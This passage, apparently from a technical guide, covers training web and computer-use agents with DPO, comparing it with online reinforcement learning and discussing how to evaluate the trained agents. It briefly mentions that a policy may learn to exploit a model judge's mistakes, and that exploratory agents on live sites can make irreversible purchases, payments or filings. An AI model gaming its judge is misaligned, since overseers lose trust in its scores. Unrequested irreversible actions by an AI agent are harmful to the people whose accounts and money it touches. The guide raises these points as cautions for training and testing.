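| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with normalised rewards | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |

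The abstract gives Llama's gain over DPO as more than 20 per cent, but these scores work out at 15 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from length normalisation, which the new method also adds. In a separate test that held length normalisation fixed, the penalty added between 0.7 and 1.9 points.

The SFT term's result for Llama seems to conflict with the agent studies, where removing the term from *Agentic-DPO* or IPR hurt performance more than removing almost any other component. A plausible explanation is that the chosen responses differed in quality. Llama-3.1-8B was already a capable chat model, and imitating the dataset's answers may have made it worse. An agent's demonstrations usually complete the task in a format that the software can read, so imitating them is safer. An SFT term is therefore a sensible default for human demonstrations that have passed the quality checks. If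 many of the demonstrations are mediocre, Bounded DPO or normalised rewards may be better, though neither has comparable evidence from agent studies.

Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens lose probability. After DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens in Llama's answers changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. In Mistral's answers, many of the tokens that fell most were full stops, line breaks and fragments of words. An action's total probability may therefore fall because of punctuation in the reasoning text, while the click itself stays as likely as before. Anyone training an agent should track the tokens that determine the click or tool call separately from the rest.

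### How far the policy can drift

Displacement is one of several ways in which preference training can go too far. The general problem is *over-optimisation*, in which a policy keeps improving on the training measure while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for the older procedure with a separate reward model. They used one fixed reward model in place of people to label the data for a second, then optimised against the second and tracked the score from the first. As optimisation increased, that score followed regular curves whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the second model.

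DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third preference loss, SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across KL budgets (limits on distance from the reference policy), even with IPO's finite target.

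Later work shows how quickly quality can fall within one run. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The DPO model won 51.8 per cent of the comparisons after one pass over the data, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. The first result is barely above chance, so the experiment is better evidence that training too long does harm than that training helps.

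Pipano and colleagues also explain why the loss permits displacement. DPO's derivation penalises the policy for moving away from the reference on any possible action. They prove that penalising it only on the actions in the dataset gives exactly the same loss, so the loss can't enforce the broader penalty. If some action outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under the narrower penalty gives every compared action at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. The shortcut meets that condition because it works as well as the star, so under that policy the star would have a probability of at most 0.07.

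An alternative, SquaredPO, divides each implicit reward by the ratio ρ = π/π_ref, which gives β log(ρ)/ρ. Its win rate stayed near 51 per cent through all four passes. This stability has a drawback for agents, because log(ρ)/ρ peaks when ρ is about 2.7, and making the chosen action more likely beyond that point lowers its reward. An agent that starts out clicking the star 1 per cent of the time needs a much larger increase than that.

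More training pairs can make the same drift less harmful, as in Tian and Goel's driving experiments.

### Choosing the settings

Training should start with SFT on the human actions. This makes those actions likely enough for DPO to work with and teaches the output format, without which *Agentic-DPO* scored zero. SFT does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues found both with and without SFT.

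The reference should be a frozen, exact copy of the SFT model that enters preference training, so that every margin starts at zero. For a fixed set of pairs, the trainer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. If a later round uses a new reference, the implicit rewards restart at zero and no longer show any earlier displacement, so the trainer should also record the chosen actions' actual probabilities.

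**Beta and the length scaling should be chosen together.** DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so the same beta has a stronger effect on longer outputs. Im and colleagues' best values were 0.01 and 0.03 for ordinary DPO, and 1 and 3 with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The two scales are consistent for a 300-token output, since 3 divided by 300 is 0.01. By the same arithmetic, a 20-token click would need a beta of 0.15 in the ordinary loss. These numbers come from chat, so they are only starting points for a search. Averaging also stops a long failed trajectory from dominating a short human one, although it departs from the original DPO derivation.

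**The learning rate should be low.** Lambert calls the rates that made DPO work surprisingly low. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Im and colleagues tried rates from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ and settled on 1 × 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Lowering the rate and raising beta also fixed ETO's single-action training.

As in ETO, the loss should count only the action tokens and mask text the agent did not write. If someone other than the demonstrator added the reasoning text, the trainer can mask that too and compare only the clicks. That keeps the loss from rewarding a writing style, but it leaves the reasoning untrained.

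**Training should stop when the chosen actions start to become less likely.** The loss can keep falling even as this happens, as in the bookmark example. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that the implicit reward of the chosen answers under DPO rose at first, then dropped markedly after step 1,000, while that of the rejected answers kept falling. The chosen actions' probabilities are unlikely to recover with more training. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, 99.6 per cent of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. One pass is a reasonable limit for a first run. The trainer should save copies of the model during training, measure the chosen actions' probabilities on held-out pairs, and test each copy on some tasks. A small fall is acceptable if the agent's success rate is still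 rising, because the probability may be going to other good actions.

**The trainer should collect new rollouts when the old mistakes have become rare.** Once the heart's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.01, the agent learns little from a stored pair that rejects it, and training on that pair mostly adds to the squeezing. The trainer can check for this by sampling a few actions from the current agent in each pair's state. If the agent rarely takes the rejected actions, the trainer should build new pairs from its current mistakes. New rollouts on the same tasks also have limits, since ETO's performance declined from the third round even though it collected new rollouts every round. Later rounds should therefore include new tasks and new human demonstrations, especially for states where the agent still fails.

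## What fixed pairs miss, and when to use online reinforcement learning

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs within each round, even if the trainer collects new rollouts between rounds. In online reinforcement learning, the current model keeps acting in the environment and learns from the rewards it receives, so the training data change as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning usually costs more, and it lets a half-trained agent make mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the fixed pairs leave out.

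### Mistakes that no pair contains

Suppose DPO has taught the agent to click the star. A small box opens, and the agent clicks "Remove" instead of "Done", which deletes the bookmark. The people who recorded demonstrations never made this mistake, and the agent's earlier rollouts never reached the box because they clicked the heart. No pair starts from the page the agent now sees, so the agent has no example of how to recover.

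Including a state in the data doesn't always teach the agent how to act there. In whole-trajectory pairs, the shop's login window may appear only in the failed rollouts, which are the rejected side. Training then makes the agent's actions in that window less likely without showing it a better one.

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, describe a similar gap in a WebShop agent. They ran DPO on the agent's own trajectories, with successes as chosen and failures as rejected. The success rate rose from 28.6 to 40.6 per cent (37.5 in a figure caption), but people averaged 50 per cent. The trained agent nearly always looked for the best match only on the first page of search results. If its successful trajectories also stopped at the first page, it could not have learned from the pairs to look further.

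### Rollouts that no longer match the agent

Stored mistakes also become less relevant as the agent improves. Suppose training raises the probability of clicking the star from 0.2 to 0.94 and lowers that of clicking the heart from 0.6 to 0.01. The agent now fails in 6 per cent of its attempts, clicking the heart in 1 per cent and "Remove" in 5 per cent. With β at 0.1, the stored pair that rejects the heart has an update weight of 0.36, compared with 0.5 at the start. It keeps most of its starting weight even though clicking the heart now accounts for only a sixth of the failures.

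In online reinforcement learning, the current agent produces the data, so each mistake appears about as often as the agent makes it. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on a successor to the computer agent UI-TARS, similarly says that human demonstrations don't reflect the actions the model would take.

### Losing other routes that work

DPO can make an agent succeed more often but in fewer ways. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, give the example of an agent buying a laptop charger. It could go to a brand's page, filter the search results or compare several products. Pairs of successes and failures don't determine how the agent should divide probability among the routes that work. The agent may learn to always use the brand's page and have no alternative if that page is blocked.

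Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) takes a successful trajectory and restores the environment to several points along it. At each point, a larger model proposes other actions and continues from each one to the end of the task. DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss to compare successful branches with failed ones. When two branches both succeed, DDO sets a target for their odds instead of preferring one.

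Suppose the reference policy favours the star over the keyboard shortcut by four to one. With DDO's default setting, the target is the square root of these odds, or two to one. The star remains more likely, but the shortcut's share of their combined probability rises from a fifth to a third. Once the policy reaches the target, training on this pair no longer changes the policy.

Ko and colleagues tested DDO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world), BabaIsAI (puzzles with changeable rules) and WebShop. They used the same branches for DPO and DDO training. The last column shows the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts, averaged over the three benchmarks.

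| Method | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success | WebShop success | Average success | Routes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO raised average success slightly but reduced the variety of routes, while DDO increased both. Two versions of DPO that allow ties between actions (0.65 and 0.60) had lower average success than ordinary DPO. In a further test on BabyAI, Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful trajectory with another valid action and let the agent continue. The DDO agent completed the task 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for the DPO agent.

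An easier way to recover the lost variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the DPO agent's choices more random. At a temperature of 1.5 instead of 0.6, the agent found 0.39 routes per attempt, and its average success fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. DDO's higher success rate is therefore a better reason to use it than its variety. DDO needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and most live websites can't.

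### A comparison in dialogue games

Earlier comparisons between preference training and online reinforcement learning gave mixed results. ETO beat PPO on all its test sets, while *Agentic-DPO* roughly matched GRPO on τ-bench. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the current model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

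In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, two forms of DPO and GRPO on dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven games and tested it on new rounds of those games and on games it had not trained on.

The training data for SFT and DPO came from the same collection of games played by many different models. SFT used successful games. Dialogue-level DPO pairs matched a successful game with a failed one from the same starting point, and turn-level pairs matched two replies to the same conversation so far. In GRPO, the student instead played each game eight times, and the results were scored with the game's own rules.

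The game score below combines how often the model followed the rules with how well it played. The last column measures how well it followed instructions outside the games.

| Training | Trained games | Unseen games | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 76.9 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 67.3 |
| SFT, then dialogue-level DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 | 68.4 |
| SFT, then turn-level DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 | 70.8 |
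| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 75.8 |

Only GRPO improved the scores on unseen games, and it barely affected instruction following. On the trained games, however, SFT did far better, and adding GRPO after SFT removed most of SFT's improvement. A developer who needs an agent only for familiar tasks might prefer SFT.

Both forms of DPO made the SFT model worse at trained and unseen games. Horst and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement was the cause, but the experiment was also a hard test for DPO. Other models had produced the rejected replies, so the pairs did not target the SFT model's own mistakes. The DPO data left out one of the seven trained games. In the turn-level pairs, every reply in a successful game counted as good, including any mistakes the player recovered from.

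The results also depended on model size. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, SFT raised the score on unseen games from 47.4 to 54.4. DPO after SFT lowered it to 45.5 with dialogue-level pairs and 50.7 with turn-level pairs. GRPO needed too much compute to run at this size, so it is unclear whether its advantage would have held.

### Exploring first and building pairs afterwards

Another option is to let the agent explore and then turn the results into preference pairs. Agent Q does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out different actions and concentrates on the promising ones:

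1. On each web page, the agent proposes several actions. A copy of the same base model ranks them by how useful they seem.
2. The search picks an action to try, favouring those with a high estimated value and those it has rarely tried.
3. The agent continues to the end of the task. The result, success or failure, updates the average success rate of every action along the way.
4. The trainer pairs two actions from the same page if their values differ by more than a set threshold. An action's value is a weighted average of its success rate and its score from the ranking.

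DPO then trains the agent on these pairs, and the improved agent can begin a new search. The model produces both sides of each pair, so the pairs contain no human demonstrations. Because the search tries alternatives on pages the agent reaches, the pairs can include recoveries from its own mistakes.

Putta and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-70B on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site. GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking was correct.

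| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitating 600 successful trajectories | 67.2% |
| Imitation, then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Imitation, then tree-search pairs without the ranking | 75.2% |
| Imitation, then tree-search pairs with the ranking | 81.7% |

Imitation accounts for 49 of the 63 points gained. The tree-search pairs still beat whole-trajectory DPO by 10 points on OpenTable, but by only 0.9 points on WebShop. Putta and colleagues think the gap is smaller on WebShop because its tasks take about 7 steps, compared with 14 on OpenTable, so the final result is enough to show which actions were good. When the trained agent also searched at run time, it completed 95.4 per cent of the OpenTable bookings.

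The search can only identify bad actions by trying them. Putta and colleagues warn that on live sites this can cause errors that are hard to reverse, for example in emails, payments or official filings. They suggest adding safety checks and human supervision.

### Asking for help within a budget

A trainer can also let the agent work normally and collect a better trajectory only when it fails. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter web agent that received tasks one at a time and attempted each once. When the agent failed, GPT-4o could attempt the same task. If GPT-4o succeeded, the researchers immediately trained the agent on both trajectories with DPO, using its latest version as the reference model.

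Calling the teacher is wasteful if the teacher fails too, so the method estimates the teacher's chance of success from its results on similar past tasks and skips the call if that chance is below about a third. The method also shortens each pair to three or four turns per side. It keeps the teacher's turns that the student is least likely to produce and the student's own turns that it is most likely to repeat.

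The table shows how many tasks the student completed on its first attempt, averaged over repeated runs. MiniWoB has short web tasks, and TimeWarp has longer ones.

| Method | MiniWoB (125 tasks) | TimeWarp (150 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30 | 14 |
| SFT on the teacher's successes | 29 | 17 |
| DPO on full trajectories | 37.5 | 41 |
| DPO with fewer calls and shorter pairs | 40.5 | 39 |
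| GPT-4o alone | 84 | 73 |

The difference between SFT and DPO suggests that the student's failed trajectories were useful. On average across DPO and SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference policy, the two efficiency measures reduced teacher calls by 22.6 per cent and the student's training compute by 52.1 per cent. With SimPO, though, they led to four fewer successes on each benchmark.

Shortening the trajectories weakens the theoretical justification for the method, because the state values cancel only over complete trajectories. The case for shortening them therefore rests on these experiments. The same approach could work with a person as the teacher, and the savings would matter more because a person's time is usually more expensive than a model's.

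### What newer agents use

UI-TARS-2 no longer lists DPO among its training stages, which are continued pre-training, SFT and online reinforcement learning with PPO. People still correct the agent, but now they do so while it is working. The latest model proposes actions with its reasoning, and an annotator accepts one or writes a better one. The resulting trajectories are used for SFT instead of being turned into preference pairs.

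The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* does not compare the two approaches on the same model, so this change doesn't show that DPO had stopped helping. It does report that the reinforcement learning stage raised success on Online-Mind2Web, a test on real websites, from 83.7 to 88.2 per cent. The training required thousands of virtual machines. The computer agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) also combines SFT with reinforcement learning.

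The best recent case for training without online reinforcement learning comes from research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT on 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. They then had it attempt each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four DPO pairs per task, and 21,000 in total. The table compares the resulting model with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

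| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, and each agent scored higher than the other on three benchmarks. However, the two agents had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Zhou and colleagues also list results for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, before and after reinforcement learning. Its scores rose by 6.7 to 15.8 points on four of these benchmarks, whereas DPO raised OffSeeker's by 1.0 to 3.9 points. A larger model may benefit more from further training, but these figures aren't evidence that DPO can replace reinforcement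 learning when the budget allows both.

Offline training also saves less money than the reported costs suggest. Zhou and colleagues report that 50 steps of GRPO cost about 350 dollars in search fees, and put the cost of their offline training at zero. But the attempts used to make the DPO pairs also needed web searches. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 attempts. At the paper's assumed 15 searches per attempt and 1 dollar per 1,000 searches, those attempts would cost at least 315 dollars. The saving is mainly for other developers, who can reuse the pairs the team has released.

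On ALFWorld and WebShop, the strongest recent results come from online reinforcement learning. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If the agent finds and picks up the right object but then fails, GRPO penalises the good steps too. The paper's method, BEACON, divides each attempt at milestones, such as picking up the object, and rewards the steps that lead to each one. It compares these steps only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone.

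In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict, at each step, whether the agent will eventually succeed. Their method, SCALE, credits an action for raising that prediction. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when the agent clicks the star, the click's immediate credit is 0.5. SCALE also counts later changes in the prediction, and reduces the influence of all this credit when the network's predictions are unreliable. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

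| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| BEACON | 94.5% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 83.8% |

PPO did much worse on ALFWorld in the original ETO experiments, but those used an older model, so the result is weak evidence against online reinforcement learning in general. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON reached 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld, while SFT on ideal trajectories reached 43 per cent. Neither study includes DPO, so they don't show how much of this gain training on preference pairs could have achieved with the same models and number of rollouts.

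Online training does not guarantee variety either. BEACON's policy became steadily less random during training, and a reward for success alone does not encourage the agent to keep a second way of completing a task.

### When to use each approach

Online reinforcement learning makes most sense when attempts are fast and inexpensive. ALFWorld and WebShop are simulations, so an agent can practise thousands of times for little more than the cost of computing. A robot needs real time for each attempt, and a research agent's searches cost money. Stored pairs save time and money in these cases, especially if the developer wants to try several models or settings on the same data.

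The risk of errors on a live site can matter more than the cost of online training. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's attempts end in a purchase that the shop won't refund. Running GRPO with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would lead to about 80 unwanted purchases. Single-action pairs built as in *Agentic-DPO* avoid this, because the environment never executes the student's proposals. Online training becomes much safer if the developer can build a realistic copy of the site for practice.

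Online training also needs a reward for every new attempt. A program can easily check whether a bookmark exists. For general web tasks that no program could check, UI-TARS-2 used a version of its own model to score attempts from the history and the last five screenshots. A policy may learn to exploit a model judge's mistakes. Preference pairs don't need an automatic reward, and they can reflect criteria that a success test misses, such as avoiding unnecessary logins.

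When attempts are safe, easy to score and need few resources, a sensible approach is to start with SFT on human demonstrations and then use online reinforcement learning. SFT comes first because GRPO trains the agent only on differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts fail and get zero reward, each reward equals the average, and the agent learns nothing from that task. Human demonstrations or corrections can supply the first successes. When attempts are risky, need a lot of resources or can't be scored automatically, preference pairs are the better choice, and the available resources are best used to collect new pairs from the current agent's failures.

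## Judging whether the trained agent is better

The DPO loss can keep falling while the agent gets worse. Trainers therefore need more detailed logs during training, and afterwards they need to test the agent by having it perform tasks.

### What to log during training

The trainer should log the margin, the separate log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected actions, and the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, on both the training pairs and a held-out set. *Reward accuracy* counts a pair as correct when the chosen action has the higher implicit reward, while *ranking accuracy* counts it as correct when the chosen action has the higher probability. Ranking accuracy is the better guide to behaviour because the agent samples from its probabilities.

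The trainer should also log how far the agent has drifted from the reference. To estimate the KL divergence, the trainer samples actions from the current agent in held-out states and averages log(π/π_ref). Using only the actions in the pairs would miss probability that has moved to other actions. In the bookmark example, the good outcome (star 0.5, heart 0.3, shortcut 0.2) has a margin of 0.16 and a divergence of 0.25. The displaced outcome (star 0.1, heart 0.01, shortcut 0.89) has a margin of 0.34 and a divergence of 1.22. Judged by margin alone, the displaced outcome looks about twice as good, but its divergence is about five times as large.

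| Pattern in the logs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Margin rises, chosen actions gain probability, rejected ones lose it | Training is working as intended |
| Margin rises, but both sides lose probability | Likelihood displacement |
| Margin jumps within the first few steps | The pairs contain an easy source difference |
| Reward accuracy rises, ranking accuracy stays flat | The agent still prefers many of the wrong actions |
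| Margin rises on training pairs but not on held-out pairs | The model is memorising the pairs |
| Drift keeps growing after the held-out margin levels off | Training is changing behaviour that the pairs don't measure |

### Why a falling loss is not enough

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on answers that people had compared. The training loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected the rankings of fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs the model originally ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

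They also prove that the trained policy ranks the chosen action above the rejected one only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c = log(p_rejected / p_chosen) and both probabilities come from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, this gives the following thresholds.

| Starting odds, rejected to chosen | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.693 |
| 3 to 1 (heart against star) | 0.640 |
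| 1,000 to 1 | 0.406 |
| e^50 to 1 | 0.007 |

The last row is realistic for agents that write reasoning text. If the human and model sides each have 50 tokens, each human token only has to be about a third as probable as the model's. A loss of 0.5 can therefore mean a correct ranking for one pair and a wrong ranking for another.

Length also distorts ranking accuracy, because longer outputs have lower probabilities. On one dataset, four preference-trained chat models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly by total probability, and 53 or 54 per cent after correcting for length. If people write shorter reasoning than the agent does, the human trajectories get higher probabilities just for being shorter, which makes the agent look better than it is. Comparing only the tokens that determine the click or tool call avoids most of this problem.

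Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers, rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still falling then, so a trainer monitoring it would not have known to stop.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that a measure must be a form of win rate to account for both the preferences in the data and how common each output is. They class DPO among the methods that do not optimise a win rate. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of DPO making a model worse. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the data contain 50 comparisons of the first and third answers but five of each other pair. DPO made the best answer the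 least likely of the three, and the average reward fell below its starting level. When the data had ten comparisons of each pair, the average reward rose.

In the unbalanced case, the trained policy still ranked the first answer above the third. That pair made up 50 of the 60 comparisons, so the policy would have a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent against the true rewards even though it had got worse. Trainers should therefore report ranking accuracy separately for each kind of pair, such as clicks, typed text and decisions to stop.

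### Why recorded steps can mislead

A trainer can easily compare the agent's choices with recorded human actions, one step at a time, without executing anything. But after DPO on human actions, agreement can rise without the agent improving. Suppose clicking the star and using the shortcut are both correct, and the agent clicks the star 70 per cent of the time, uses the shortcut 25 per cent of the time and wrongly clicks the heart 5 per cent of the time. If training moves all of the shortcut's probability to the star, agreement with a recording of the star rises from 70 to 95 per cent, but the agent chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time both before and after training.

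Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive a bound that shows what recorded steps leave out:

success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps, M is the average probability of the recorded action, and η is the average probability of other valid actions. C is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a state and how often the recordings contain it. The bound assumes that the agent visits only states found in the recordings. When M is 0.9, η is 0.07, H is 10 and C is 1, the agent succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time. If η is 0 instead, the bound guarantees nothing, even though M is the same. If η stays at 0.07 but drift raises C to 3, the guarantee falls from 70 to 10 per cent.

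Their experiments support the warning about drift, although they used reinforcement learning on recorded steps instead of DPO. Across saved copies of the models, accuracy on recorded steps correlated with success in live tasks at 0.89 with a KL penalty and 0.63 without one. In another comparison, a version that never wrote reasoning scored 43.4 per cent on recorded web steps, against 42.7 for one that did, but only 12.2 per cent on live phone tasks, against 25.2. Part of this mismatch may come from comparing websites with phones, since the version that reasoned also scored higher on recorded phone steps.

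Recorded tests are more reliable when they accept more than one way to do a task. *OpenCUA* (2025) accepts several actions at each step, and its scores clearly rise with agents' success in live tasks of up to 15 steps. *ElderBench* (2026) merges several people's routes through a phone task into one graph, and an agent succeeds if its actions reach the end of the graph and it declares the task finished. However, a recording can't show whether an agent recovers from a mistake. *UItron* (2025) reports that models consistently scored higher on live tasks than on recorded ones, and attributes this to the chance to recover. Recorded steps are useful for quick checks during training, but the final comparison should use live tasks, or a realistic copy of the site if mistakes on the real one would be harmful.

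### Two baselines

If the DPO agent beats the SFT model it started from, the gain may come from the extra training rather than from comparing chosen and rejected actions. The trainer should therefore continue SFT on the same chosen actions for the same number of updates, with an equally well-tuned learning rate. This baseline should include any changes made to the data for DPO, such as the varied formats that accounted for most of the gain from *Agentic-DPO* on StableToolBench.

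Another useful baseline is to train on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in a random half of them. If the resulting agent improves as much as the one trained on the original labels, the preferences did not cause the gain. If the loss includes an SFT term, that term should use the human actions in both runs, so that only the preference labels differ. This baseline can't show whether the original labels reflected quality or authorship, because shuffling removes both kinds of information, so the earlier checks on the pairs are still needed.

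### How certain is a gain of 3.9 points?

The larger UI-TARS model scored 18.8 per cent on OSWorld's 369 tasks after SFT and 22.7 per cent after DPO. The published figures average three runs, but suppose each came from a single run on separate samples of tasks. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.188 × 0.812/369 + 0.227 × 0.773/369) = 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points. The gain of 3.9 points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about 19 per cent of such comparisons.

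Comparing the agents task by task makes the test more precise, because both tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Suppose both agents solve 12.5 per cent of the tasks, only the DPO agent solves another 10.2 per cent, and only the SFT agent solves another 6.3 per cent. The success rates are the same as before, but the standard error is now

√{[0.102 + 0.063 − (0.102 − 0.063)²]/369} = 0.021

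This agrees with the rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score.

Repeated runs also help, because an agent's score varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and always picking the most likely token did not remove the variation. Wang calls this run-to-run variation *prediction noise* and separates it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of one set of tasks over another equally good set. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so the table is based on the assumption that it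 makes up three quarters of the variance.

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Paired, one run each | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Paired, three runs each | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Paired, ten runs each | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Paired, unlimited runs | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Under this assumption, about four runs of each agent would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 3.9 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The remaining 1.1 points are data noise, which only more tasks can reduce. The new tasks should also be of different kinds, because fifty tasks in the same spreadsheet program provide less evidence about new programs than fifty tasks in fifty programs. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when tool-using agents should act or step back, resamples whole families of similar tasks to calculate its uncertainty.

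Training adds its own randomness, which re-testing one trained agent can't reveal. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measured it for methods that automatically evolve agents. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points across repeated tests of the same agent, and up to 12.3 points across agents from separate runs of the same method. In nine papers on such methods, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points.

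These methods are not DPO, but the same arithmetic applies. If repeated training changes each method's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error in the table's last row rises from 1.1 to 3.0, the same as in the single unpaired comparison. Training each method three times lowers it to 1.9. When the gain is small, training a few times with different random seeds is therefore more useful than testing one agent many times.

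Comparing results task by task is also useful, because the total can stay almost the same while many individual outcomes change. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), one model completed 83 of 200 tasks in one test condition and 82 in another, but the outcome changed on 53 tasks. Some outcomes would change in any rerun, so the trainer should run the SFT agent twice to count them. If the DPO agent fails many more tasks than that among those the SFT agent completed, the trainer should look for a skill that training has damaged.

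### What a success rate leaves out

An agent can complete a task and still behave badly, so the trainer needs separate tests for the following.

To detect side effects, a script can record the bookmarks, wish lists, files, messages and payments before and after each attempt, and flag every change the task did not require. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, checked every run in two of its experiments for rule-breaking. Detecting rare harms takes many attempts. If none of 369 attempts ends in an unwanted purchase, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent.

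**Needless steps.** *BacktrackAgent* (2025) counts a task as successful even if the agent takes a different route or keeps navigating after completing it. This allows for alternative routes but hides unnecessary steps. The trainer should compare the number of steps on tasks that both agents completed. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to solve longer tasks will look less efficient.

To test whether the agent asks when it needs to, the trainer can write two versions of each test task, one that names the bookmark folder and one that doesn't. The agent should ask only when the folder isn't named. The trainer should report how often the agent asks in each version, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score if only the incomplete tasks were counted. *Agents' Last Doubt* also uses matched scenarios to compare methods.

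**Copied habits.** The trainer can test whether an agent depends on familiar names and formats by renaming tools and switching the action format, as in the tests for *Agentic-DPO*. To test for habits copied from people, the trainer can block the usual route, for example by hiding the star, and check whether the agent still uses the shortcut. The trainer can also count detours that were common in the human recordings but never helped, such as opening a menu and closing it again. If these become more frequent after DPO but not after continued SFT, the agent probably learned to prefer them from the comparison in DPO.

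The more measures and saved models a trainer compares, the more likely one is to look better by chance. Ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false difference. The trainer should therefore choose the measures and thresholds before seeing any results, and use separate tasks for selecting a saved model and for the final test.
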